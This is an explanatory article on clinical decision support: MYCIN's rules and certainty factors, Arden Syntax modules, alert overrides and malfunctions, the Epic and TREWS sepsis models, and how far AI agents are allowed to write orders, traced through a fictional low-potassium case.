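# From rule-based clinical decision support to AI agents: what changed and what it means for patient safety

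## What clinical decision support does

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients information or advice about a particular patient's care. Examples include a warning that two drugs interact, a reminder that a vaccination is due, a score for the risk that a patient will deteriorate, and a list of possible diagnoses. The first such computer systems date from the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes them as time-consuming to use, poorly connected with other software and often limited to academic settings. Most of today's systems run inside the programs clinicians already use to keep notes and order treatment.

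For most of its fifty-year history, clinical decision support software gave advice and a person acted. AI agents, the newest kind of system, can also enter data in a patient's record, prepare a drug order or send a message. A bad order may harm the patient unless somebody notices and stops it, whereas bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it.

### The parts of a system

Decision support needs data about the patient, medical knowledge, a method that joins the two, an output, and a person who responds. For a drug that the kidneys clear, the data are the patient's latest kidney tests, and the knowledge is that people with poor kidney function need a smaller dose. The method compares the prescribed dose with the recommended one, the output is a message on the screen, and the prescriber either changes the dose or keeps it.

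A fault in any one of these parts can spoil the result. Sutton and colleagues describe a reminder to vaccinate patients whose spleen has been removed, which leaves them prone to serious infection. The reminder depended on an entry in the patient's problem list, the record's summary of current and past conditions. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry, so the reminder could not appear for them. The medical knowledge and logic were sound, but clinicians had not entered the data the software needed. The eventual remedy was a second piece of decision support to improve the problem list.

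Clinical decision support includes more than pop-up warnings. A tip sheet from CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare programme, cites a federal rule under which decision support is "not simply an alert, notification, or explicit care suggestion". *The Basics*, a US government introduction, also counts patient summaries, templates for notes, and order sets, ready-made bundles of orders for a given condition. An order set doesn't interrupt anyone, but it strongly influences treatment because the items already on the list are the easiest to order. The person who responds to decision support may be a doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist or the patient.

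### Records, orders and alerts

The electronic health record, the computer system that holds a patient's notes, results and orders, is large. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test environment for AI agents built from the de-identified records of 100 Stanford hospital patients. Five years of data came to 785,207 entries, or nearly 7,900 per patient, excluding free-text notes. Almost three quarters were observations such as laboratory results and vital signs, and each patient had about 220 medication orders on average. A person or program making a decision about such a patient sees only a small part of the record.

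Other programs usually access the record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a technical standard that the major vendors support and that covers both reading and writing. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), another test environment for agents, the software can read laboratory results, notes and existing orders, and can create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. A program that can read a record therefore needs little technical change to write to it, but the hospital decides separately whether to allow this.

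When a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist prepares it and a nurse gives it. Hospitals with electronic order entry handle at least part of this process by computer, which makes the moment of ordering a natural place for decision support. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction warnings in primary care, describes typical checks, such as whether the dose suits the patient's kidney function and whether the new drug interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes.

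When a check finds a problem, the software usually shows an alert. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* distinguishes active alerts, which require the user to do something, from passive ones, which don't require a response. Dismissing an alert and carrying on is called an alert override. Many overrides are correct, since the clinician often has information that the software lacks. But Sutton and colleagues describe alert fatigue, in which people who see too many trivial alerts begin to dismiss important ones too.

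### Three methods

The oldest method is the rule-based system, which applies rules that people have written in the form "if this is true, do that". The rules are based on published research, local practice or both. Drug-interaction alerts are among the most widespread examples. Rules can also restrict what clinicians order. Sutton and colleagues cite a children's cardiac intensive care unit where a rule limited the scheduling of routine blood panels to a 24-hour interval. The unit projected savings of $717,538 a year and saw no rise in deaths or length of stay.

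A predictive model is a formula fitted to past patients' data that outputs a probability or a score, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital within a month. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI integrated into their records in 2024. Large language models, which are trained on text and produce text, give less structured advice, such as a summary, an answer to a question or a suggested diagnosis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI in their records and a further 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Individual doctors have adopted AI faster. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of the 1,692 physicians in an American Medical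 Association survey in early 2026 used AI in their work. That figure covers any professional use, so it is weak evidence of how many rely on AI for decisions about patients.

A clinical agent pursues a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again until it stops. In most agents today, a language model chooses the next step. A tool call is a request the agent makes to other software, and a write action is a tool call that changes something outside the agent, such as a record, an order or a message. Jiang and colleagues use pneumonia to illustrate how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can answer a question about the standard hospital treatment, while an agent could look up the patient's allergies, other drugs and earlier cultures, calculate the risk scores, and then queue the antibiotic orders for a physician to sign.

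A product's name doesn't reliably show whether the program chooses its own next step. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a product that offers voice-driven search, patient summaries and bedside charting. Charting is a write action, but a program can turn speech into a chart entry without choosing what to do next.

The three methods can work together. For example, an agent can call up a risk score from a predictive model and then send an order that a hand-written rule blocks. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that prediction, generation and goal-directed action are capabilities that can coexist in one system. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, broadly describe an evolution from rules through prediction to agents, although they see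 agents as extending the older systems. The first account is more useful for thinking about safety because it allows for combinations of methods.

### Method and authority

A system's authority is separate from how it works. Authority means which actions the system is permitted to take and whether a person must approve them first.

A program that only recommends doses can still determine most of the doses patients receive. *Implementation and evaluation of a nurse-centered computerized potassium regulation protocol* (Hoekstra, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2010) evaluates GRIP-II, a Dutch intensive care program that used fixed rules and formulas to calculate how fast a pump should deliver potassium. Doctors had previously made these decisions. Under GRIP-II, the nurse took a blood sample, received a recommended rate and set the pump. Formal involvement by physicians fell from 1.3 times per patient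 per day to 0.04. After the first five weeks, the program's advice governed potassium delivery more than 95% of the time, without a physician stepping in or anyone overruling it. Nurses and doctors could still overrule the program, and very abnormal results triggered a request to notify the physician.

Potassium control improved, with the share of low readings falling from 2.4% to 1.7% and that of high readings from 7.4% to 4.8%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and staff also measured potassium somewhat more often in the later period, so the program may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, a simple method had taken over a decision that doctors used to make case by case. Another rule-based tool, at Heidelberg, came closer to acting by itself. According to Sutton and colleagues, it could automatically switch patients to the hospital's preferred drugs in 91.6% of 202 medication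 consultations, with no errors.

The pneumonia agent that queues antibiotics for a signature uses a far more elaborate method than either program, but it cannot start a drug itself. Dinc and Ardic include clinician approval of high-impact decisions in their definition of "agent". Requiring approval is a sensible policy, but it describes the authority somebody has chosen to give the agent, and the agent would work the same way without that requirement.

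A system's method determines what kinds of mistakes it makes, and its authority determines whether anyone has a chance to stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. A hospital can therefore make a system safer by narrowing its authority, even if its method is unreliable, while giving more authority to a fairly reliable system can make it dangerous.

### A patient with low potassium

The following case is fictional, and its doses are not treatment guidance. A hospital patient's morning blood sample shows a potassium level of 3.2 mmol/L (millimoles per litre; American sources use mEq/L, which gives the same number for potassium). The hospital's threshold for replacement is 3.5 mmol/L. Its instructions call for 10 mmol of potassium by mouth for every 0.1 mmol/L below the threshold, which makes 30 mmol for this patient.

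Two facts are easy to miss in the record. A later blood test shows that the patient's kidney function has worsened since the sample, and a colleague has already ordered 30 mmol of potassium, which no nurse has given yet.

Too little or too much potassium can kill. Beekhuizen (2026) explains in *Potassium Disorders* that about 98% of the body's potassium is inside the cells. The difference in concentration across the cell membrane sets the resting voltage from which nerves and muscles, including the heart, fire. Low potassium delays the heart's electrical recovery between beats, which can set off dangerously fast rhythms, according to *The Frequency and Association of Dyskalemias With Types of Arrhythmias*. High potassium can disturb the conduction of the heartbeat and cause muscle weakness or paralysis. Kim, Valerio and Knobloch (2023) report in *Potassium Disorders* that death rates in the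 general population were 49% higher in people with potassium levels below 3.0 and 22% higher in those with levels above 5.5. These are associations, and the illnesses that disturbed potassium levels probably caused some of the excess deaths.

A potassium level of 3.2 is only mildly low. As many as one in five hospital patients have a level below 3.5, and hospitals routinely give them potassium. The evidence for doing so is weaker than such routine use suggests. *Correcting Hypokalemia in Hospitalized Patients Does Not Decrease Risk of Cardiac Arrhythmias* points out that much of it comes from animal studies of severe deficiency. Patients with heart disease are an exception, and Kim and colleagues advise keeping their levels between 4 and 5. For most other patients, a short delay to check the record carries little risk.

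According to Kim and colleagues, 10 mmol of potassium is usually expected to raise the blood level by about 0.1. The colleague's 30 mmol should therefore raise this patient's level from 3.2 to 3.5, and a duplicate order would bring the total to 60 mmol and the level to about 3.8. That is harmless in someone with healthy kidneys. But the kidneys remove about 90% of the potassium a person takes in, and this patient's are failing to keep up. The level may already have risen since the morning, and more of each new dose will stay in the body. GRIP-II adjusted for this by using a long-run pump rate of 4 mmol an hour for a patient with normal potassium clearance and 1 mmol an hour for a patient with a quarter of that clearance. The 3.2 reading is therefore out of date, the standard dose assumes healthy kidneys, and even the colleague's order should be reviewed.

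Both oversights are plausible. *Factors contributing to an increase in duplicate medication order errors* (Wetterneck, Walker and Blosky, 2011) reports that duplicate orders rose sharply in two intensive care units after electronic ordering was introduced, despite robust decision support. Staff often entered replacement orders for potassium and similar salts just before a shift change and again just after it, because the system did not reliably display completed orders. In a Swiss survey, *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, doctors still describe systems that miss duplicates and others that flag duplicates where there are none.

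Looking only at the potassium result can also cause problems unrelated to the dose. PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, describes a real case in which a doctor chose the hospital's order set for low potassium based only on the potassium value. The patient's magnesium was also low, as is common when potassium is low, but nobody replaced it. During the potassium infusion, the patient's heart went into a dangerous fast rhythm and the patient stopped responding.

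One of the test tasks that Jiang and colleagues set for agents is almost identical to this case. The agent must check the latest potassium and, if it is below the threshold, order 10 mEq for every 0.1 of the shortfall. The instruction doesn't include checking kidney function or existing orders, so software that followed it literally would order this patient another 30 mmol.

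## Rule-based systems: how they work and where they fail

The best-known early rule-based system is MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It was more elaborate than most later drug alerts, but its rules had the same basic form.

### How MYCIN worked

MYCIN's developers first planned something closer to a modern alert. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, it would have monitored antibiotic prescriptions and warned doctors about inappropriate ones. That would have meant linking three Stanford computers, which held the pharmacy, laboratory and bacteriology data. The group also realised that a program would need a specialist's knowledge to identify inappropriate prescriptions. So they built a consultation program instead. A doctor sat at a terminal, typed answers to questions and received advice on the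 likely organisms and the drugs to use.

MYCIN kept its medical rules separate from the part of the program that applied them, so specialists could add or correct a rule without anyone rewriting the rest. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes an original set of 200 rules, which grew to almost 500 by 1978. A typical rule, RULE037, applies when the organism's identity is not yet certain. If the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, the rule assigns a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

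The program used backward chaining, meaning it started from a question and worked back to the facts needed to answer it. Suppose the question is which drug to give. One rule recommends clindamycin or one of several alternatives if the organism is *Bacteroides*, so the program must first identify the organism. Another rule, shown in lecture slides from MIT, identifies *Bacteroides* from its staining, shape and response to oxygen. The program then tries to establish those three facts.

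The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* outlines the procedure. The program checks whether it already has the fact. If not, it looks for a rule that would establish the fact and tries to prove each of that rule's conditions in the same way. If no such rule exists, it asks the user. The doctor therefore answers only questions relevant to the current problem. A doctor could type WHY to see the reasoning behind a question. *Methods for Generating Explanations* notes that printing the rule can be enough of an explanation.

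### Certainty factors

Clinical evidence is seldom conclusive. The specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so MYCIN's developers attached a certainty factor (CF) to most conclusions. The CF ranges from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true).

The program calculated a conclusion's certainty by multiplying the rule's own certainty factor by that of its least certain condition. RULE037 had a factor of 0.8, so if a doctor was sure of the stain and shape but only 0.7 certain that the organism was aerobic, the conclusion's certainty was 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The program generally ignored conditions with a certainty of 0.2 or less, which kept it from asking the doctor about remote possibilities.

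Often two rules supported the same conclusion. The program then combined their factors with this formula:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't matter. A third rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9.

The formula treats every rule as independent evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that the total climbs quickly towards 1 even when each rule is weak (ten rules of 0.3 each give 0.97). If several of those rules depend on the same finding, the program in effect counts that finding several times.

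Conflicting evidence caused a different problem. The first version subtracted the combined opposition to a conclusion from its combined support. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the support to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold. One contrary finding could therefore keep a conclusion below the threshold however much evidence supported it. In about 1977 the group began dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two strengths, which raised the result for the same evidence to about 0.99.

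A certainty factor of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% probability. Some factors also reflected the cost of missing a disease. For example, MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe favoured belief networks, which link findings and diseases through explicit probabilities. MYCIN's builders knew about many of these flaws by 1976 but didn't fix most of them, largely because the program's advice was good.

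### The blinded evaluation

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. They collected ten prescriptions for each case: one from MYCIN, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from five Stanford specialists, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside experts rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

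The experts rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists (range 42.5% to 62.5%) and 30% for the student. Both MYCIN and the doctors who had treated the patients covered every treatable organism, but the doctors used more drugs to do so. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three antimicrobials when one or none would have been enough.

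The study used only ten cases, and MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, against 50 for the best Stanford specialist. It is safer to conclude that the program matched the specialists on this task than that it beat them. MYCIN's 65% is the share of its ratings that were acceptable. It is not an accuracy rate, because the experts often disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

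But MYCIN never entered routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running only in a research setting. Three years later, Yu and colleagues still listed its acceptability to doctors, effect on patients, cost and legal implications as open questions. The program's lack of a connection to the hospital's data was also a practical obstacle, because a doctor had to type in each patient's findings. The evaluation avoided most of this work because every case came as a finished summary.

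### Rules inside the patient record

Later rule-based systems could run on the hospital's own computers, which already held most of the data. Arden Syntax, a standard language for writing such rules, dates from around 1990. HL7, the standards organisation that also publishes FHIR, maintains it. Each rule is a separate file, called a Medical Logic Module, that holds the knowledge for one decision. Its "data" part specifies where to find the values the rule uses, "evoke" names the event that triggers the rule, "logic" tests the conditions, and "action" states what happens if the test succeeds.

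Slightly simplified, the rule for the fictional patient with low potassium looks like this:

```
data:
  new_result := event {new blood potassium result};
  potassium  := read last {blood potassium, mmol/L};
evoke:
  new_result;
logic:
  if potassium < 3.5 then
    dose := 10 * (3.5 - potassium) / 0.1;
    conclude true;
  else
    conclude false;
  endif;
action:
  write "Potassium is low. Suggested oral dose in mmol: " || dose;
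```

The rule works in the opposite direction from MYCIN. A new laboratory result triggers it, and it moves forward from the data to a conclusion without requesting missing information. It suggests another 30 mmol for this patient because its conditions don't include kidney function or existing orders.

A programmer could make the module check the latest kidney test and any active potassium order, and withhold the suggestion if either made it unsafe. But somebody would then have to decide how recent the kidney test must be, how poor a result must be to block the suggestion, and whether a potassium infusion duplicates a potassium tablet. Such details often go wrong. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that arose from the way a drug is given. Some produced false alerts, and others suppressed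 alerts that should have appeared.

The text inside the braces is another weak point. It stands for a local database query that each hospital must write for itself. Two hospitals can share the same medical logic and get different results if one has connected it to the wrong data.

The action in this module is a message. If the hospital's software allows it, a programmer could replace that line with an instruction to place the order, without changing the trigger or the logic. The rule's mistakes could then reach the patient without a prescriber's decision.

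### How much decision support changes care

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 providers. The trials covered on-screen tools in general, including some that used prediction formulas, so the results aren't specific to hand-written rules. The systems increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so an average system would raise the figure to about 45%, leaving more than half of patients without it.

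Effects on health were smaller, with a median improvement of 0.3 percentage points across the 30 trials that reported clinical endpoints such as reaching a blood pressure target. Some systems changed clinicians' behavior much more than others, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 percentage points in recommended care. Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of this variation, so a hospital can't assume that copying a successful system will reproduce its results.

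Two design features were associated with larger effects. Systems that required clinicians to record a reason for declining a recommendation did 4.8 points better than those that didn't, and systems that let clinicians carry out the recommended action directly did 4.4 points better. These figures compare different trials, so other differences between the trials may be responsible, but they suggest why developers have wanted to reduce the steps between advice and action.

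### Alert overrides and alert fatigue

Clinicians dismiss most alerts, which is probably one reason the average effect is small. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of warnings about blood thinner dosing, prescribers followed the advice in 34.2% of 243 encounters. Kwan and colleagues suggest that alert fatigue plays a part.

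However, clinicians are right to dismiss many alerts. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists reviewed 3,612 technically valid alerts over 22 months and judged 56.0% of the critical alerts and 75.8% of the noncritical ones irrelevant. The most common reason was poor software performance, including rules that needed to take more data into account. If most of a system's critical alerts are irrelevant, a high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are careless.

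In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) counted 51.1 million alert events at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, in the first six months of 2023. Most were passive or never appeared on a screen, but about 3.7 million, or more than 20,000 a day, interrupted someone. The analysis of overrides left out drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings, so it covers only part of the burden.

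Of roughly 1,500 different interruptive alerts, eleven produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these eleven about 95% of the time and the rest about 75%. The most frequent one warned doctors that nobody had verified the patient's home medicines. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the medicine list before the pharmacist finished checking it, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Another prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment. Diagnoses such as depression in the problem list triggered it, even when the patient had come to hospital for something else, and nurses overrode it 98% of the time.

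Fixing those few rules looks more promising than telling clinicians to pay closer attention, but some will be hard to remove because the hospital keeps them to satisfy regulators. The override rate also doesn't show how many of the dismissed alerts were correct, which is the most important fact about safety.

### A rule that blocked treatment

A hospital can also respond to overrides by making an alert harder to dismiss. The University of Pennsylvania tried this in 2006 for orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The hospital's pharmacists already phoned prescribers who ordered the combination, but some still prescribed it.

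*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to either the usual phone call or a near-absolute block. In the second group, the computer would not process the new order. A message told prescribers who wanted to start warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, and those who urgently needed the antibiotic had to call the pharmacy. Prescribers could bypass the block on the computer only by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia.

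The block changed prescribing. After 57% of the 194 alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases in which the block would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end of the study.

But the block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The university's ethics board judged these events serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had at first been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether leaving the control group without it was ethical.

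The delays in treatment exposed the four patients to risk, but a review of their records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine said that none of the four was harmed. It is unclear whether the block did more harm than good overall. Strom and Schinnar note that nobody had reviewed the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs, which would have shown how many suffered bleeding or other complications from the combination.

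The logic was little more than "if the patient is on one drug and someone orders the other, stop the order". Yet stopping the order was a delegated action, because it took effect without a person approving that case beforehand. A clinician could reverse it, but until someone did, the patient went without the drug. Blocking an order can have consequences as serious as placing one, so a rule that can do so needs as much testing as one that places orders.

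### Silent malfunctions

Unlike the warfarin rule, some rules stop working as written, and a missing alert is much harder to notice than an unwanted one. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

The first involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage thyroid function. A rule suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code and got no alerts, but none would have been due in their first year. The number of alerts then fell so gradually that nobody noticed until February 2013, when one of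 the researchers happened to use the rule in a demonstration and it failed. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 alerts never appeared.

After that discovery, the team plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over time. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped appearing for 850 days. Somebody had added conditions about sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, without specifying which values should count. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule could never trigger the reminder. The error suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts but probably affected far fewer children, since the same alert could appear several times for one child.

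The other two failures produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once. In one case, after a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear. In the other, a separate drug-classification service stopped listing any drugs in the group that includes aspirin, so doctors saw suggestions to start such a drug for patients already taking one. Despite the quick complaints, the hospital needed several weeks to find and fix the cause.

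Brigham had built its own record system, so these failures might have been specific to that system. The team therefore surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for clinical software, at other US organisations. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and none was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including problems with code changes and software upgrades.

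A rule can also go wrong when nobody has changed the software. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that technical staff found no logical error in the alert and no change to it. The hospital had recently ended universal masking for COVID-19, and the rule no longer matched how people worked.

### The safety properties of rules

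Before the potassium module is used on patients, a pharmacist can read it and see that it doesn't check kidney function. A tester can run it with potassium levels of 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 and confirm that only the first produces a suggestion. If a strange recommendation appears later, an investigator can compare the patient's data with the text of the rule and find the condition that triggered it. Because of these advantages, developers also use rules to check the actions of AI agents.

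Hospitals get the benefit of rule-based systems only if they maintain the rules. Staff at Brigham had no routine for retesting existing rules after editing a different one, though retesting might have caught the lead-screening error. Their manual change log, kept in a database, was incomplete and the automatic log had a fault, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out how the rule had been written. They recommended testing existing rules after every relevant change and monitoring how often each alert appears.

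Tracing a conclusion to a rule doesn't explain why the rule is medically sound. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules link findings to diseases but leave out the underlying knowledge of disease that justifies those links. Someone editing a rule later may therefore remove one of its conditions because they don't understand its purpose.

A rule gives the same answer every time it receives the same data. This makes a fault easy to reproduce, and one correction can fix it for everyone. The Brigham team repaired the amiodarone rule the day after finding the problem, but until then the fault had affected every new patient on the drug. Similarly, the potassium module will suggest 30 mmol for every patient with a level of 3.2, including those whose kidneys are failing, until somebody adds a check for kidney function.

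## Predictive models and language models that give advice

The potassium rule needs only one blood test, but no single test identifies sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment matters, but the early signs are ambiguous. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a US hospital where an older, rule-based alert appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. Other illnesses can meet the same criteria, so developers turned to predictive models, which weigh many measurements together.

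### From patient data to an alert

To build a predictive model, developers take the records of past patients, label each patient as having had the condition or not, and have a computer find the formula that best separates the two groups. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, each finding adds to or subtracts from a total, z, which a fixed function converts into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

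Suppose a model starts every patient at −4 and adds 1 for a fast pulse, 1.2 for low blood pressure and 0.8 for a raised white cell count (these weights are invented). A patient with none of the three stays at −4, which converts to a 2% probability of sepsis. A patient with all three has a total of −1, which converts to 27%. In a real model, a computer calculates the weights from data, so the output can be a true probability, whereas MYCIN's certainty factors came from specialists' judgement. If the model is well calibrated, about 27 of every 100 patients given a probability of 27% have sepsis.

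The hospital must then choose a threshold, the score above which the software shows an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the threshold gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The model flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis. About 30% of the alerts (40 of 135) are therefore correct.

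Most of the alerts are wrong because patients without sepsis greatly outnumber those with it. Lowering the threshold finds more cases but adds false alarms. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 90% and cut specificity to 80%, the model would find five more patients with sepsis but raise 95 more false alarms, and only 19% of alerts would be right. The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is where the hospital uses the model. On a ward with only 10 cases per 1,000 patients, the original threshold would produce 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones.

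The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed case does, how much work a false alarm causes and how soon alert fatigue sets in, so the formula can't determine it.

Researchers often summarise a model's accuracy across all thresholds as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The AUC does not reflect how common the condition is, so a model with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alarms.

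### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which released its sepsis model in 2018. The model used a form of logistic regression to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model triggered alerts for 18% of all patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Patient Safety Solutions gives the sensitivity as 33% and the specificity as 83%.

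In every 1,000 stays, about 70 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 23 of them, missed 47 and raised about 158 false alarms, so about one alert in eight was correct. The study also found that 95% of the patients the model didn't flag were free of sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% of all patients who were free of it.

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had relied on billing codes, which vary between hospitals and services. Epic had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was of little use to hospitals or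 patients.

The timing of the data makes a large difference. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a reported success rate of 87% for the Epic model, which fell to 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% using only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The original model also counted antibiotics among its inputs. An antibiotic order is good evidence of infection, but only because a doctor already suspects one, so an alert at that point may be accurate and still add nothing.

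Michigan's result doesn't hold for every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of hospitals, which found that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, where a good warning would be especially valuable.

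### TREWS

Johns Hopkins developed a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with continuing advice from nurses and intensive care doctors. A clinician who receives a TREWS alert is expected to assess the patient, then use the software to confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis.

The main study of TREWS's effect on patients followed 590,736 people in five hospitals. The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. The relative reduction was about 19%.

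The study was observational and didn't randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so something other than the alert may explain this difference. A less busy team may answer alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways. Patients with obvious sepsis may differ from those with confusing symptoms in ways the adjustment missed. Because TREWS had flagged all 6,877 patients, the study compared only fast and slow responses to an alert and can't show how many of these patients would have died in a hospital without TREWS.

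*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a trial that showed reduced mortality, but the study's design doesn't support that description. The article also argues that TREWS did better than Epic's model largely because nurses and doctors were involved. That is plausible, but the Michigan study measured how well Epic's scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it, while the TREWS study compared deaths among patients whose alerts got prompt or late responses. Neither study tested both systems on the same patients.

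### Sepsis prediction since 2022

Evidence about patients' outcomes is still scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies examined effects in real care as well as diagnostic accuracy. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Because the trial was randomised, the alerts probably caused the improvement, but faster treatment doesn't guarantee that more patients survive.

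Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train this version on their own patients, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis.

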